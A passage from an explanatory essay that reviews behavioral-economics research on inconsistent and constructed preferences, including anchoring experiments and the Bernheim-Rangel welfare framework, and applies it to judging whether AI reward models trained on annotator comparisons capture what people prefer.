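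Often there is no such order. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. At both times they knew what apples and Mars bars were like, so we can't decide between the choices by trusting the informed one.

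### Comparing options side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied the difference between joint evaluation, in which people see two options together, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of one of his experiments. Students set salaries for computer science graduates applying for a job that used an unfamiliar programming language. Candidate A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in the language. Candidate B had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. A got the higher salary when students saw only one candidate, but B got the higher salary when they saw both.

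Hsee thinks people find it hard to judge whether 10 programs is a lot, so experience counts for more when they can compare candidates. Sher and McKenzie think instead that people use the candidates in front of them to guess what is normal. They asked students to estimate low, average and high levels of experience among the applicants, then gave these estimates to other students. The estimates were enough to reproduce the reversal, even though each of the other students evaluated only one candidate.

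A made-up salary rule shows how this could work. Let $n$ be the number of programs a candidate has written and $\bar n$ the average that the student guesses:

$$\text{salary} = 50{,}000 + 10{,}000\,(\text{grade} - 3) + 200\,(n - \bar n)$$

Suppose students guess the average from whatever they see:

| Candidates shown | Guessed average | Salary for A | Salary for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | $58,000 | |
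| B only | 70 | | $51,000 |
| Both | 40 | $52,000 | $57,000 |

If students used the same guess for both candidates, B would come out $5,000 ahead of A, whatever that guess was. Separate evaluation favors A only because it lets the guess change from one candidate to the other. This is a good reason to trust joint evaluation here, and it doesn't assume that anyone had ranked the candidates beforehand.

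But the $200 per program is also a guess. If most applicants had written thousands of programs, a difference of 60 would be trivial, and A's better grades should probably decide. McKenzie and colleagues therefore expect joint evaluation to be better when the options are representative, but not when they are misleading. They also suggest giving people the missing information, such as the average score on an unfamiliar test. That would improve separate evaluation too, so joint evaluation seems to get its authority from the information it provides rather than from the side-by-side layout.

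### A building code for preferences

More information won't settle the choice between the two traffic programs. Readers already know the deaths and the costs, but they have no settled view of how much to spend to prevent a death. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for such cases. They suggested judging a constructed preference by how well people built it, for example by whether they considered their main objectives and faced the trade-offs between them.

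Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had made a similar proposal for environmental values in 1993, when they compared survey designers to architects. They wanted people to divide a complex value into parts, weigh the parts against each other, and combine the results, instead of naming a single price for the whole.

For the traffic programs, such a procedure might begin with a person who values a life saved at $400,000 when matching and $800,000 when choosing. An analyst points out the conflict, and the person thinks it over and settles on $700,000. That is above the threshold of about $614,000, so they now rank Program X above Program Y. By this standard, a reward model that scores Y higher has missed their preference, even though they had no stable ranking when the interview began.

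The comparison with building also shows the proposal's limits. An inspector checks a house's wiring and foundations, not whether it matches an earlier house on the site, so very different houses can pass. Similarly, an equally careful interview might have ended at $500,000 and favored Y. Standards for interviews can rule out careless procedures, but they may leave several good ones that give different answers.

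### Preference purification and the inner rational agent

Economists who practice preference purification treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and hope to find a single answer by reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgment. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, the choice that has authority is the one the person would make under those conditions.

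Infante and colleagues test this idea with a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect Joe's health and how much he would enjoy it. But if Joe's values don't determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health, perfect reasoning can't determine it either. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and makes no error by taking it. So choices can depend on context even when the reasoning is perfect.

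Infante and colleagues argue that to rule this out, economists have to assume that each person contains an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would form its preferences. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* also points out a difficulty with defining the agent's choices as those people make when they divide their attention correctly. Even equal attention to every attribute is ill-defined, because health and slimness could count as one attribute or two.

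Some economists use statistical models to remove distortions from people's preferences. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. They fit a model of the patient's choices that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, then remove both effects and use what remains to choose the treatment.

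In an experiment with coffee mugs, people who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. If extra weight on losses explains the whole gap, sellers weigh the loss of the mug about 2.3 times as heavily as choosers weigh the gain. This method removes the extra weight and takes $3.12 as the purified value, which assumes that the sellers' price is the mistaken one. Infante and colleagues agree that owning the mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

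### Replies to the objection

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions whether these criticisms succeed. According to the reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), *‘On the Econ within’*, he thinks we can discover Joe's preference without supposing that there is an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that his health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets.

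Infante and colleagues answer that Joe's regret may also depend on context. He regrets the cake in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. If asked which reaction represents his true self, he may answer differently depending on where he is. This argument is convincing for the Joe they describe, but other people may be more consistent. If someone regrets cake at the mirror, at the counter and an hour after eating it, Hausman's conclusion seems reasonable.

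A defender of purification can also define purified preferences as those of a coherent version of the person who is otherwise as similar as possible. This requires only a standard of coherence, not a hidden process or inner agent. But if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this means choosing fruit and still intends to eat cake, he can become coherent by giving up either intention, and the standard doesn't determine which he should give up.

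The statistician Leonard Savage faced a similar choice about his own answers. He had preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he had also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences violated the axioms of his theory, so he imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets to decide each prize. On 89 of the tickets, the two options in each pair paid the same. On the other 11, both pairs offered the same choice between $500,000 on every ticket and $2,500,000 on ten tickets but nothing on one. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error.

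This is about as good as elicitation gets, since an expert had plenty of time to work through the problem and endorsed the result. Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with the expert's reasoning, but they see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. Someone else might have trusted the second preference more and revised the first.

### The order of information and experience

Philosophers have proposed a more ambitious version of informed choice, called full-information accounts. These roughly equate a person's good with what she would want for her own life if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, both intellectually and imaginatively (Norlin 1995, reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati). Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach "unworkable".

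*Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, describes two ways a fully informed adviser might learn what different lives are like. The adviser could live them one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would change how the adviser experienced the later ones. Someone who has spent decades as a touring musician cannot experience village life the way a person who has never left the village does. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next. The adviser would then judge each life while living it, but the judgments might conflict, and it is unclear who could settle the conflict.

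Order can matter in much smaller decisions. According to query theory, the reasons people think of first make opposing reasons harder to recall. Suppose someone's reason for choosing the cleaner air has a strength of 3, their reason for choosing the computer has a strength of 4, and whichever they think of second loses 30% of its strength. The air wins by 3 to 2.8 if they think of its reason first, and the computer wins by 4 to 2.1 if they think of its reason first. The person has the same information either way, so "what they would choose if fully informed" has two answers.

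Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed would change a person's motives so much that the resulting judgments would have no authority over the original person. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the full-information account against her, partly by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of their motivation. The same online discussion describes a more modest reply by Stephen Campbell, who proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

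Campbell's reply seems enough for most of what annotators do. They don't need to live several lives to compare two explanations of why the sky is blue. A developer can also test for order effects by showing half the annotators the arguments for a response first and the other half the arguments against it first. If both groups favor the same response, the order doesn't matter. If they disagree, the developer needs a reason to privilege one order, and having all the information can't be that reason because both groups have it.

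Asking people which procedure they trust may not settle the matter, because their views about that may also be conflicting or poorly considered. Asking what they would trust after careful reflection requires deciding what counts as careful reflection, which was the original question. It is also not enough that people who go through a procedure approve of it, since a course of persuasion that turned Joe into a devoted cake eater might also leave him grateful for it. Several procedures could therefore be equally defensible and give opposite answers.

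### Authority without a preference to reveal

*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares the problem to keeping a watch's battery charged. We do so because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would be pointless. Likewise, if a person's answer creates the preference, it is hard to see why we should improve the conditions under which they answer.

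One way of asking can have more authority than another partly because people's preferences depend on beliefs about the options, and those beliefs can be false. An annotator in a hurry may pick a response without noticing that it contains a false claim. Extra time helps the annotator find the error. The error existed before the annotator answered, even if the annotator had not yet ranked the two responses, so the better method tracks something independent of the answer. The programmers' case is similar because there is a fact about how much experience is normal. This reason for favoring a method no longer applies once people know everything relevant and still answer differently, as the workers choosing snacks probably did.

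A person's endorsement can also give one way of asking authority over the others. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, describes Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. Edelman proposes counting only choices that express a person's values and, for other choices, asking whether the person wishes the situation had been different. If Janet does, she has given a reason to discount her choice. This authority is like an arbitrator's, whose decision binds two parties because they agreed to accept it, not because it matches a decision that already existed. But it depends on the agreement being stable. If Joe says both at the mirror and in the cafeteria that he wants to be consulted at the mirror, his answers there have a claim to override the others. If he instead endorses whichever answers he is giving at the time, neither set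 has authority over the other.

Sometimes a decision requires one consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor "regularise" the patient's answers, adjusting them to fit a usable model without claiming to have found hidden preferences. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead discard choices made under impaired conditions and accept the gaps that remain. A developer could also regularise annotators' answers, but could not then claim that another reward model misses what people want just because it used a different adjustment.

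The view therefore justifies some criticisms of reward models and not others. Suppose hurried annotators favor a confident response that contains a false claim, but would reject it if they noticed the error. A reward model trained on their picks misses their preference, judged by any way of asking that gives them the facts. Now suppose well-informed annotators compare two accurate responses to a grieving user, one gentle and one blunt, and favor whichever they read first. A critic who says the reward model should have scored the blunt one higher must explain why people should read the blunt one first.

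## The view that inconsistent choices can guide judgments without true preferences

Sometimes several careful ways of asking give opposite answers, and nobody has a good reason to favor one of them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose keeping all the answers and using whatever they have in common, without trying to find out which one reveals what the person really wants. In their approach, choices provide guidance "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

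A reward model can therefore miss something even if no preference came first, by contradicting a choice that the person makes however anyone asks.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by its menu and its ancillary condition. The menu $X$ is the set of options. The ancillary condition $d$ covers features that may affect what people choose but that an evaluator doesn't count as part of the options, such as their order, the default or an anchor. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options a person is willing to choose in that situation. Then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

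$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every situation } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y \in X$$

This approach requires deciding which features of a choice situation belong to the options. If all of them did, no option would ever appear in two situations, and one choice could never guide another. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its color belongs to the car. The moment at which the person chooses doesn't carry over in the same way, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, the tone of a chatbot's reply belongs to the reply, while the reply's position on the annotator's screen and the use of a rating instead of a comparison are ancillary conditions.

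### Three replies judged in three ways

Suppose an annotator judges replies A, B and C by three methods, and picks whichever comes out higher:

| Method | Ranking | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | A, B, C | A | A | B |
| Separate ratings | B, A, C | B | A | B |
| Side by side after fact-checking | A, B, C | A | A | B |

The annotator never picks C when A or B is available, so both are unambiguously chosen over C. A and B are unranked, because the ratings favor B and the other two methods favor A.

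Of the six possible rankings of three replies, only A, B, C and B, A, C are compatible with everything the annotator does consistently. A reward model that puts C first misses under every method. One that ranks them A, C, B also misses, even though two of the methods put A first too.

### Why the relation cannot cycle

A circular relation would make a poor standard, because every option in the circle would be worse than another. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. From a menu of all three, the person couldn't choose B because A is there, C because B is there, or A because C is there. But the person has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer circles.

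The argument requires choices from the full menu, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs. With only pairs, someone might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and the relation would be circular. Asking for the best of the three removes the cycle. If the person picks A, then C is no longer unambiguously chosen over A, which leaves only A over B and B over C.

A and C are now unranked, so the relation isn't transitive. A reward model that preserves the other two rankings must still score A above C, because numerical scores are transitive. Since the rankings never form a circle, any finite set of options can be scored without contradicting an unambiguous choice. A reward model could therefore meet this standard perfectly, even for a person whose choices are very inconsistent.

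Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than this relation does without overruling a choice. If a criterion puts $x$ above $y$ and the relation doesn't, the person has chosen $y$ at least once with $x$ available. The criterion would therefore imply that the person could have done better.

### When one odd answer erases a ranking

Suppose an annotator chooses A over B in 99 formats, but B over A in one format that labels B "recommended". The view then leaves A and B unranked, which seems too strict.

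Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with resolving inconsistent choices by picking the option chosen in most situations. First, there is no fixed number of situations to count, because anyone can invent more variations of a format. Second, people may choose best under a rare condition, such as the only format in which annotators notice a mistake.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, do count, and they count more than the number of conflicting choices. For each choice, they ask how many options on the menu a proposed ranking $P$ places above the one the person chose. These are the options that would have to swap places with it to make the choice fit the ranking. Let $f(X,a)$ be the share of the data in which the person chooses $a$ from menu $X$. The best ranking is the one with the smallest total:

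$$\sum_{(X,a)} f(X,a) \times \big|\{x \in X : x\,P\,a\}\big|$$

They call this smallest total the swaps index. In the example, the annotator's picks from all three replies are A, B and A. The ranking A, B, C needs one swap in three choices, for a total of 1/3, while B, A, C needs two, for a total of 2/3, so A ranks first. But if the developer adds two more rating formats and the annotator picks B in both, the totals become 3/5 and 2/5, and B ranks first. As with averaging, the result depends on which formats the developer used.

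The swaps index and the unambiguous choice relation can rank the same two options in opposite ways. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that works out as follows if the rare choices each make up 1% of the data:

| Menu | Choice | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ | $x$ | 49% |
| $y$, $z$ | $y$ | 49% |
| $x$, $z$ | $z$ | 1% |
| $x$, $y$, $z$ | $y$ | 1% |

The swaps index selects the ranking $x$, $y$, $z$, which conflicts with only 2% of the data. But the person never chooses $x$ when $z$ is available, so $z$ is unambiguously chosen over $x$. The person also never chooses $z$ when $y$ is available. A reward model consistent with both facts has to score $y$ above $x$, which conflicts with 49% of the data.

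If the rare choices are slips, the swaps index is the better guide. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it recovers a person's true preference under many models in which people choose with randomness. Lu and Netzer, who extend the index to ordinary consumer choice, find that this result depends on a condition that some models of interest violate. The index is therefore most useful to someone who thinks there is a true preference behind noisy choices. If there is no true preference, the index gives a compromise among the person's choices, and contradicting that compromise is less serious than contradicting a choice the person always makes.

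### Learning from people who choose consistently

Another objection is that the relation may leave too many options unranked to guide anyone. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it approaches an ordinary complete ranking as the inconsistencies in someone's choices shrink. This helps where different methods mostly agree, but not with A and B.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that researchers usually observe each person under only one frame, meaning one way of presenting the choice, so they can't tell who would have chosen differently under another. The relation also provides no information about the people whose choices change with the frame.

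Their solution starts from groups. Suppose 40% of customers let an internet company use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% do if they have to opt out. Assume that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that a default only ever pulls people toward itself. The 40% who opted in went against the default, so they would share their data under either policy. Likewise, the 35% who opted out would refuse under either. Together these consistent choosers make up 75% of customers, and the share of them who favor sharing is

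$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 53\%$$

Goldin and Reck apply this to a firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrollment was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they were enrolled automatically. So 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under both policies, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll.

It is harder to say what the other employees wanted. If they had preferences, the share of all employees who preferred to enroll could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck narrow this down with further assumptions. They estimate that about 71% of the inconsistent employees preferred to enroll, assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have similar preferences. The estimate is 56% if they assume that people accept the default when the choice matters little to them.

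On the construction view, inconsistent choosers may have no preferences to estimate. Citing Fischhoff, Goldin and Reck note that if these choosers have no preferences that should count, the analysis ends with the 77.7%. However, they assume that consistent choices reflect preferences, which would be false if some employees stayed out of the plan under both policies because they gave too little weight to the future.

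A developer could use the same method on annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators favor A over B in a side-by-side choice, a different random group favors A only 45% of the time in separate ratings, and nobody would favor B in the choice but A in the ratings. Then 45% favor A in both formats, 30% favor B in both, and 25% favor A only in the side-by-side choice. Among the consistent annotators, A wins by 60% to 40%. An equal mix of both formats would show A winning by only 57.5% to 42.5%, because it still counts the inconsistent annotators, who split evenly between the replies.

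### Which answers to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel let an evaluator discard some choices before working out the relation. Discarding choices can only add rankings, because fewer choices are left to conflict. But evaluators can produce almost any ranking if they are free to discard any choice that conflicts with the ranking they want.

Under this framework, an evaluator should discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car, so an evaluator should look instead at what they do when they are paying attention. A choice counts as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and their choices in better situations contradict it. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from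 outside the choices, such as a test of what the person knew.

Even if we ask people which of their choices should count, we still need a standard, because their answer is one more choice. Adding it to the data can only leave more options unranked.

The three replies show how easily discarding judgments can go wrong. Suppose the developer keeps only the judgments that annotators made after checking the facts. One row of the table remains, and A now ranks above B. But annotators in that row also compared the replies side by side, and nobody collected ratings after a fact-check. If annotators still rated B higher after checking the facts, the conflict would return. The developer should collect those ratings before concluding that checking the facts resolved the conflict.

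Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that an evaluator should start with a model of how people choose. Suppose an annotator prefers reply A to B and B to C, but reads only the first two replies in a list and picks the better one. When A comes last of the three, the annotator picks B, so the unambiguous choice relation leaves A and B unranked. A model of limited attention would recover the preference for A over B.

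Bernheim and Rangel could get the same result by discarding the lists in which A came last, but they would have to know that the annotator stopped reading. Evidence of this, perhaps from eye tracking, would support both approaches. Without it, the model is a guess, and Goldin and Reck point out that models that are hard to tell apart can lead to different conclusions about what people prefer. The model-based approach also assumes a true preference, which this view was meant to avoid.

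Bernheim later gave the approach a different basis in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which revises the premises of conventional welfare economics. The paper proposes first identifying the choices that merit deference, then building a criterion from them. It distinguishes direct judgments, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to achieve those things. For example, nobody can correct a user about which of two poems they enjoy more, but a user who picks a piece of code because it looks likely to run can be wrong, and the evaluator may discard that choice.

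This standard is workable, but it is less useful when we don't know what the annotator was trying to judge. For example, an annotator who picks a reply containing a false claim may have missed the error or may have wanted a good story.

### Preferences as ranges

An unranked pair might mean that we don't know which option the person prefers. A more recent interpretation is that the preference itself is imprecise and specifies only a range. Philosophers already treat some beliefs this way. For example, an adviser might sensibly put a student's chance of getting an academic job between 3% and 10%, because an answer of 3.5% would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

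The person in the example valued a life saved at $400,000 when matching and $800,000 when choosing. If that range is their preference, it doesn't rank the two traffic programs, because the cost of each extra life saved falls inside it.

Without further assumptions, the range can't be treated as limits on a hidden exact value, because if both methods were biased upward, that value could be below $400,000. Treating the range itself as the preference avoids this problem, but a wide range will leave many decisions open. An evaluator could respond by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people and adding other evidence, such as how people fare afterwards, but would then no longer be asking only what people prefer.

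### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden goes further and gives up preference satisfaction as the goal. With his opportunity criterion, he judges an arrangement by what it allows people to choose, whatever they turn out to want. He defends the criterion on contractarian grounds, looking for arrangements that each person could agree to, and argues that this approach puts opportunity before welfare. By this criterion, a chatbot that offers the user both reply A and reply B does better than one that offers only A. We can make this comparison without knowing which reply the user prefers, or whether the user would choose the same one tomorrow.

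On this approach, one can't accuse a reward model of missing a preference, but one can object that it led the chatbot to stop writing replies like B, so users who would have chosen B no longer can. The other views tend to overlook this useful criticism. However, a reward model has to score individual replies during training, and the criterion gives little help with that.

More options can also make it harder to choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The opportunity criterion ranks the larger display higher. The unambiguous choice relation does not rank taking strawberry jam against taking nothing, which seems a fairer reading of what the shopper did.

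Sugden's case for abandoning preferences altogether depends partly on the objection that his rivals assume an inner rational agent. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach withstands this objection, so the objection lends his case less support. Thoma seems right as long as evaluators discard choices only for misinformation. If they kept discarding choices until the rest were consistent, they would be assuming the inner agent again. Bernheim also answers Sugden in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) and identifies limitations of the opportunity approach.

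### Partial rankings as objectives

Most AI systems pursue an objective that ranks every outcome. The objective could instead be a partial ranking, or a probability distribution over complete rankings. For the three replies, a distribution might give a probability of 2/3 to the ranking A, B, C and 1/3 to B, A, C. C would then certainly rank last, but the order of A and B would be uncertain. Unlike a partial ranking, a distribution needs weights, which brings back the problem of how to count formats.

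A separate argument for uncertain objectives comes from ethics. Several impossibility theorems appear to show that no complete ranking of outcomes for a population can satisfy certain strong moral intuitions at once. If the objective can be uncertain, the theorems instead imply a minimum amount of uncertainty.

Leaving the comparisons between A and B out of the training data wouldn't be enough to preserve a partial ranking, because a Bradley-Terry reward model would still give each reply a score. If A happened to get 2.0 and B 1.7, training would shift the language model toward A for no reason that came from the annotators. The developer could instead train one reward model for each elicitation method, and reward a change from one reply to another only if every model scores the new reply higher. A change from C to A would then be rewarded, but a change from B to A would not.

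The developer also has to decide what the system may do when two replies are unranked. Suppose it may swap them freely. Let A and B be unranked, and let A′ be a copy of A with a typo. The annotator prefers A to A′ under every method, but the typo is minor enough that B and A′ are also unranked. The system could then replace A with B, and B with A′. Neither swap goes against an unambiguous choice, but the final reply is worse than the first under every method. To prevent this, the system has to compare each new reply with all the earlier ones, not only with the one it would replace.

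## Which parts of people's valuations stay stable when the question changes

Bernheim and Rangel's standard is useful only if people rank a fair number of pairs the same way however they are asked. Experiments with anchors, the arbitrary numbers people see before giving a valuation, help show which pairs those are. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, and the number it landed on influenced their estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. That question has a correct answer, but it is less clear that there is one for how much someone would pay for a keyboard.

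### Bids that followed a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

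Students with higher digits bid more for every product. These are some of the average bids from the fifth of the class with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |

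Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The ratio of the mean bid for the rare wine to that for the average wine was also nearly the same in the lowest fifth (1.36) and the highest (1.35).

Comparisons between unlike products were less stable. Students in the lowest fifth bid more for the book than for the rare wine, while those in the highest fifth did the reverse. But each fifth had only about 11 students, so this could be due to chance.

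Anchors can change how people rank things as well as how much they value them, because a bid ranks a product against money. Offered either the keyboard or $30, a typical student in the lowest fifth would take the money, while one in the highest fifth would take the keyboard. The rankings that stayed the same were between two products of the same kind, where one was plainly better.

### An acceptable range and a first choice inside it

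The students may have been guessing at shop prices, so to rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used a sound nobody sells. They had 132 people listen to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would listen to it again if paid 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear further screams of 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

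The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the group without an anchor for 44. Across the three groups, the average price was 28 cents for the shortest scream, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. The ratios between the prices for the three lengths were about the same in every group.

Ariely and colleagues explain such results by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. That person would easily say yes to the average wine at $3 and no at $80. At $25, which is within the range, they have no clear answer but must give one, so they might say yes for an arbitrary reason. To stay consistent, they must then value the average wine at $25 or more, and the rare wine higher still. Their later answers fit the first,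 forming a sensible pattern around an arbitrary level, which Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

Another of their experiments shows the process at work. They had 90 students price screams ten times as long, after considering an anchor taken from their social security numbers. Some priced the shortest scream first and others the longest:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
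|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The two groups' first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close, although one scream was six times as long as the other. Students then adjusted up or down from their first price, so one group priced the same 300-second scream at $5.56 and the other at $3.65.

First answers also outweighed later anchors. In an experiment with 44 students and three different sounds, half considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45. The order shouldn't have mattered if students had treated the anchors as information about what the sounds were worth.

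### Why consistent answers do not prove a prior preference

One row of the table of screams can't show whether those students knew what a minute of noise was worth to them. Their prices rise with duration, which would happen if each student consulted a fixed value, but also if students made up the first price and then avoided contradicting themselves. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers every past choice and accepts transitivity will never violate it, wherever the first choice came from.

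Other signs of orderly preference are just as weak. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose.

Researchers can detect an arbitrary starting point only by comparing people who started in different places. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff did this in 1998 with household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the prices people gave for a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both as when different people priced each. People seem to have made their prices consistent with each other once they could see both quantities. Confusion about quantity probably doesn't explain the difference, since most people can tell how many rolls are in a pack.

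People may still have had preferences beforehand. Something must explain their range of acceptable prices and their knowledge that a longer scream is worse. Someone who believes they had an exact price beforehand can also treat the anchor's effect as a bias and look for the true price in the group that saw no anchor, which asked for 44 cents on average. But the members of that group also had to name a first price, and they may have chosen it just as arbitrarily. We can't tell from the consistency of their later answers whether they did.

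### Paying for a poetry reading, or being paid to attend

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer persuades his friends to pay for the chance to whitewash a fence. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people can be similarly unsure if an experience is worth having at all.

Researchers told 146 students that their professor would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. Then they announced that the reading would be free. Of the students asked about paying, 35% were interested in attending, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

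The first question might have suggested to students how good the reading would be, so in a later version the professor read a minute of the poem aloud beforehand. Both questions appeared on the same page, and students answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number ended in an odd or even digit, so they could see that which question they got had nothing to do with the poetry. The effect was at least as large, with 49% of one group willing to attend for free compared with 9% of the other.

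In these studies, the anchoring question changed whether people preferred going or not going. In a third study, students priced readings of different lengths. Those who had first considered paying offered more for six minutes than for one, while those who had first considered being paid demanded more for six minutes than for one. Both groups' prices were orderly, but they implied that a longer reading was better for the first group and worse for the second.

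Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and acknowledge that some experiences are clearly good or bad. We wouldn't expect a question about payment to make people want a toothache. But preference reversals between bets show that the order in which people rank options can also change. That order therefore seems to stay stable only when people already have a consistent view of whether more or less of something is better, and the options differ mainly in how much of it they offer.

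### How large the effect is in later experiments

Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the original results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the 2003 shopping experiment with UCLA students, using random numbers from a computer. The correlation between anchor and bid was close to zero for all six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the 2003 experiment. They found weak anchoring effects when people set selling prices for products, and none when they priced simple lotteries.

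Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using screams of up to 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the original experiment, the difference was about 50%. They couldn't fully compare the results because the original data had been lost.

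Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the Bologna experiment was not a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and the experiment was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. They also suggested comparing the effect of the anchor with the effect of duration. By the percentages that Maniadis and colleagues report, lengthening the scream from 10 to 60 seconds raised prices by 134% in the original and 84% in Bologna, and the anchor's effect was 37% as large as the duration effect in the original and 34% as large in Bologna. This is a good reply because the Bologna students named lower prices and reacted less to both the anchor and the duration, so the smaller anchor effect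 is weak evidence about anchoring in particular.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) posed a harder challenge in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They gave 316 people a bottle of wine and had each roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. Participants said whether they would sell at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest acceptable price by about 2 cents, an effect indistinguishable from zero. After reviewing 19 earlier studies, Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that anchors affect valuations only when people could take them to be informative. Even a social security number may meet that condition, since about a third of the participants in one older experiment thought theirs was informative.

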